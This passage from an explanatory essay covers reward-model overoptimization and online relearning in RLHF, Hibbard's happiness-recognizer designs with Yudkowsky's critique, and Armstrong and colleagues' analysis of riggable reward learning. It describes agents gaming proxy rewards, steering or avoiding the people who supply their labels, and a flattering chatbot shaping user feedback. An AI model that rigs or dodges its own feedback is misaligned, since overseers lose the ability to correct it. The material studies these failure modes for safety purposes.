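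The theorem guarantees only a gain of this kind, which may be tiny. It shows that a suitable proxy and λ exist but gives no way to find them. It also doesn't show that a developer's existing proxy would help at any λ.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an AI limits the value it can produce. They see the promise of superintelligence as doing things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. If one plan in a trillion from the trusted distribution would cure a cancer, a quantilizer can choose it reliably only if q is about one in a trillion. The bound then allows a trillion times the harm of the trusted distribution, which is almost no protection. A limit is most useful for tasks that people already do fairly well.

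### Hibbard's second design

In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard replaced the fixed recognizer of 2001 with one that keeps learning. He thought this would be safer because the world was changing and intelligent machines would change it further.

The new machine has two sets of learning processes. A recognizer learns to identify humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when "the currently recognized set of humans" agrees with it. The rest of the machine learns how to act, and is rewarded for human happiness as the recognizer currently measures it. Hibbard compared this to people, who learn to read each other's expressions throughout their lives.

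The design's circularity could cause trouble. Those whom the recognizer classifies as human also determine whether it is right. If it ever classifies a talking doll as human, the doll's agreement also counts as evidence, including evidence that other dolls are human.

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky on 5 June 2006 to criticize this design instead of the old one. Yudkowsky answered a week later that both had the same problem, because an AI also has to recognize agreement, and nothing guarantees that it will classify agreement as people do. The example of molecular speakers that chirp praise was meant to illustrate this. Yudkowsky offered to mention the "two-layer system" in a footnote.

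On 15 June Hibbard told Yudkowsky that the newer ideas were "more likely" to produce a friendly AI. He said this was about the best anyone could do, since he didn't think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever. He also said he would intervene if somebody wanted to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper.

Yudkowsky was right that the second design still depends on a learned category, but he passed over a difference between the designs. Until the AI can build molecular speakers, it can get agreement only from people, who can reject the drawings, masks and dolls that it mistakes for happy humans. The 2001 recognizer would get no such corrections once it was finished. Whether those corrections would also teach the AI to reject molecular speakers depends, again, on how it generalizes.

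### Fresh labels during training

Chatbot developers can do something similar by asking people to compare the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model on their choices. The developers decide who counts as a labeler, so an error in the reward model can't cause a doll to be counted as one.

Marklund and colleagues suggest online learning of preferences to reduce risk without giving up capability. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. In their toy case, a proxy fixed in advance needed at least 2,300 bits because it had to cover 1,000 possible environments. A designer who could wait until the agent knew which environment it was in would need only about 2.3 bits, but the agent would have to wait for the answer before acting. Marklund and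 colleagues leave open when continual updating prevents catastrophe.

Wolf and colleagues tested relearning over four rounds. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the latest policy's new answers to 1,000 prompts. The team then trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it.

The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed above zero at KL divergences where it had collapsed in the first round. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the last proxy four times as much data. But proxies trained only on the newest labels also prevented the collapse, so it matters that the labels cover the policy's current outputs. The gains leveled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every version.

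Correcting the reward model doesn't automatically correct a policy that learned from the old one, so it also mattered where each new policy started. Restarting from the original policy every round was the most reliable choice. When the team instead kept training the previous round's policy, that policy couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

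Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the reward model much more often. They compared collecting all labels beforehand, retraining from scratch after every 25,600 choices, and adjusting both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. The most frequent updates worked best when the system also selected informative pairs of answers for the judge to compare. The policy wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and a hundred small networks predicted which answer in each pair the judge would prefer. The judge then saw the pair whose predictions varied most. When a prompt asked about the sentiment of a comment, for example, comparing "Positive" with "Neutral" was useful, but comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" was not.

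With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices would match a billion, but the projection extends the curves far beyond their data. Frequent updating was not enough by itself. In their tests, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed unless the team added a small positive constant to every training signal. Since such a simple change helped, the collapse may have come more from unstable training than from exploitation of the reward model.

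In this experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced people. Because it both supplied the labels and judged the final answers, the experiment couldn't reveal the reward model's errors. The results are good evidence that relearning makes better use of labels, but weak evidence that it prevents exploits.

A policy that supplies its own questions can also leave gaps in what people judge. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang (2026) notes that such a policy may abandon little-explored kinds of answers too early, including some that people would value highly. Zhang's remedy is a bonus for uncertain answers. This is sensible when exploring means showing somebody a strange text, but an AI that acts in the world could cause a disaster by trying an uncertain action.

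### When relearning keeps pace

Relearning works by trial and error, so people must be able to notice and undo the errors. They could do this with the GPT-4o update, but not with the failure in Yudkowsky's story.

Suppose that between one update of the recognizer and the next there is a probability r that the AI does something irreversible. The probability of getting through m updates safely is

(1 − r)ᵐ.

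If r, the chance of an irreversible failure per update, stays at 0.1%, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 updates is 63%. If r starts at 0.1% and halves with every update, the total risk stays below 0.2% no matter how many updates there are. Relearning therefore limits the total risk only if corrections reduce r faster than the AI's growing abilities increase it. Frequent updates help only to the extent that each one teaches the recognizer about future failures.

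Developers can also slow the search down to give the labels time to catch up. Asghari and colleagues penalized the policy for moving away from a running average of its own recent versions, which they call an anchor:

new anchor = η × old anchor + (1 − η) × current policy,

where η is between 0 and 1. An ordinary KL penalty ties the policy to its original state. This one lets it go anywhere eventually, but discourages large jumps. Combining the two remedies in this way avoids much of the cost of a permanent limit. But the supply of labels still has to grow with the search, and Aouad and colleagues' rule suggests that it may have to grow very fast. The labelers also have to recognize a bad outcome when they see one.

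### Control over the labels

Even accurate and frequent labels don't help if the AI can influence them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximize it. The paper's example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask.

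Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. The agent may even give up some reward to rig it. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

An agent may also avoid learning which goal is correct. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. An agent that hadn't asked gave equal weight to the two goals, so it went straight for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9, but its reward by the correct standard was −0.1. Hibbard's AI could similarly avoid asking people about a plan it predicted they would reject.

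In an uninfluenceable process, by contrast, facts outside the agent's control determine the right reward function, and the agent can only discover them. If both parents are certain to give the same answer, the child has nothing to gain by choosing between them.

These results concern agents that plan to maximize whatever reward function they end up learning. Ordinary RLHF doesn't directly train a policy to do this, because each update scores answers with the current reward model. The policy can still affect its future labels without planning to. If the labels are users' clicks, a flattering chatbot may change what its users expect and reward.

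Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. Suppose an AI has to maximize the reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour, but the AI can write its own. If it instead has to maximize the reward function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the AI on, writing its own gains it nothing. Applied to Hibbard's design, this method would base the standard on the judgments people would have made without the AI, so altering people or building molecular speakers would no longer change it.

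Making the learning process uninfluenceable gives up much of the benefit of relearning. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", and that an uninfluenceable one requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. They would have to define "asking" and "parent", for example, which again raises Yudkowsky's question of what counts as agreement. And people in a world without the AI would never have seen the outcomes it produces, so their judgments might be of little use in the cases where the recognizer most needs correcting.
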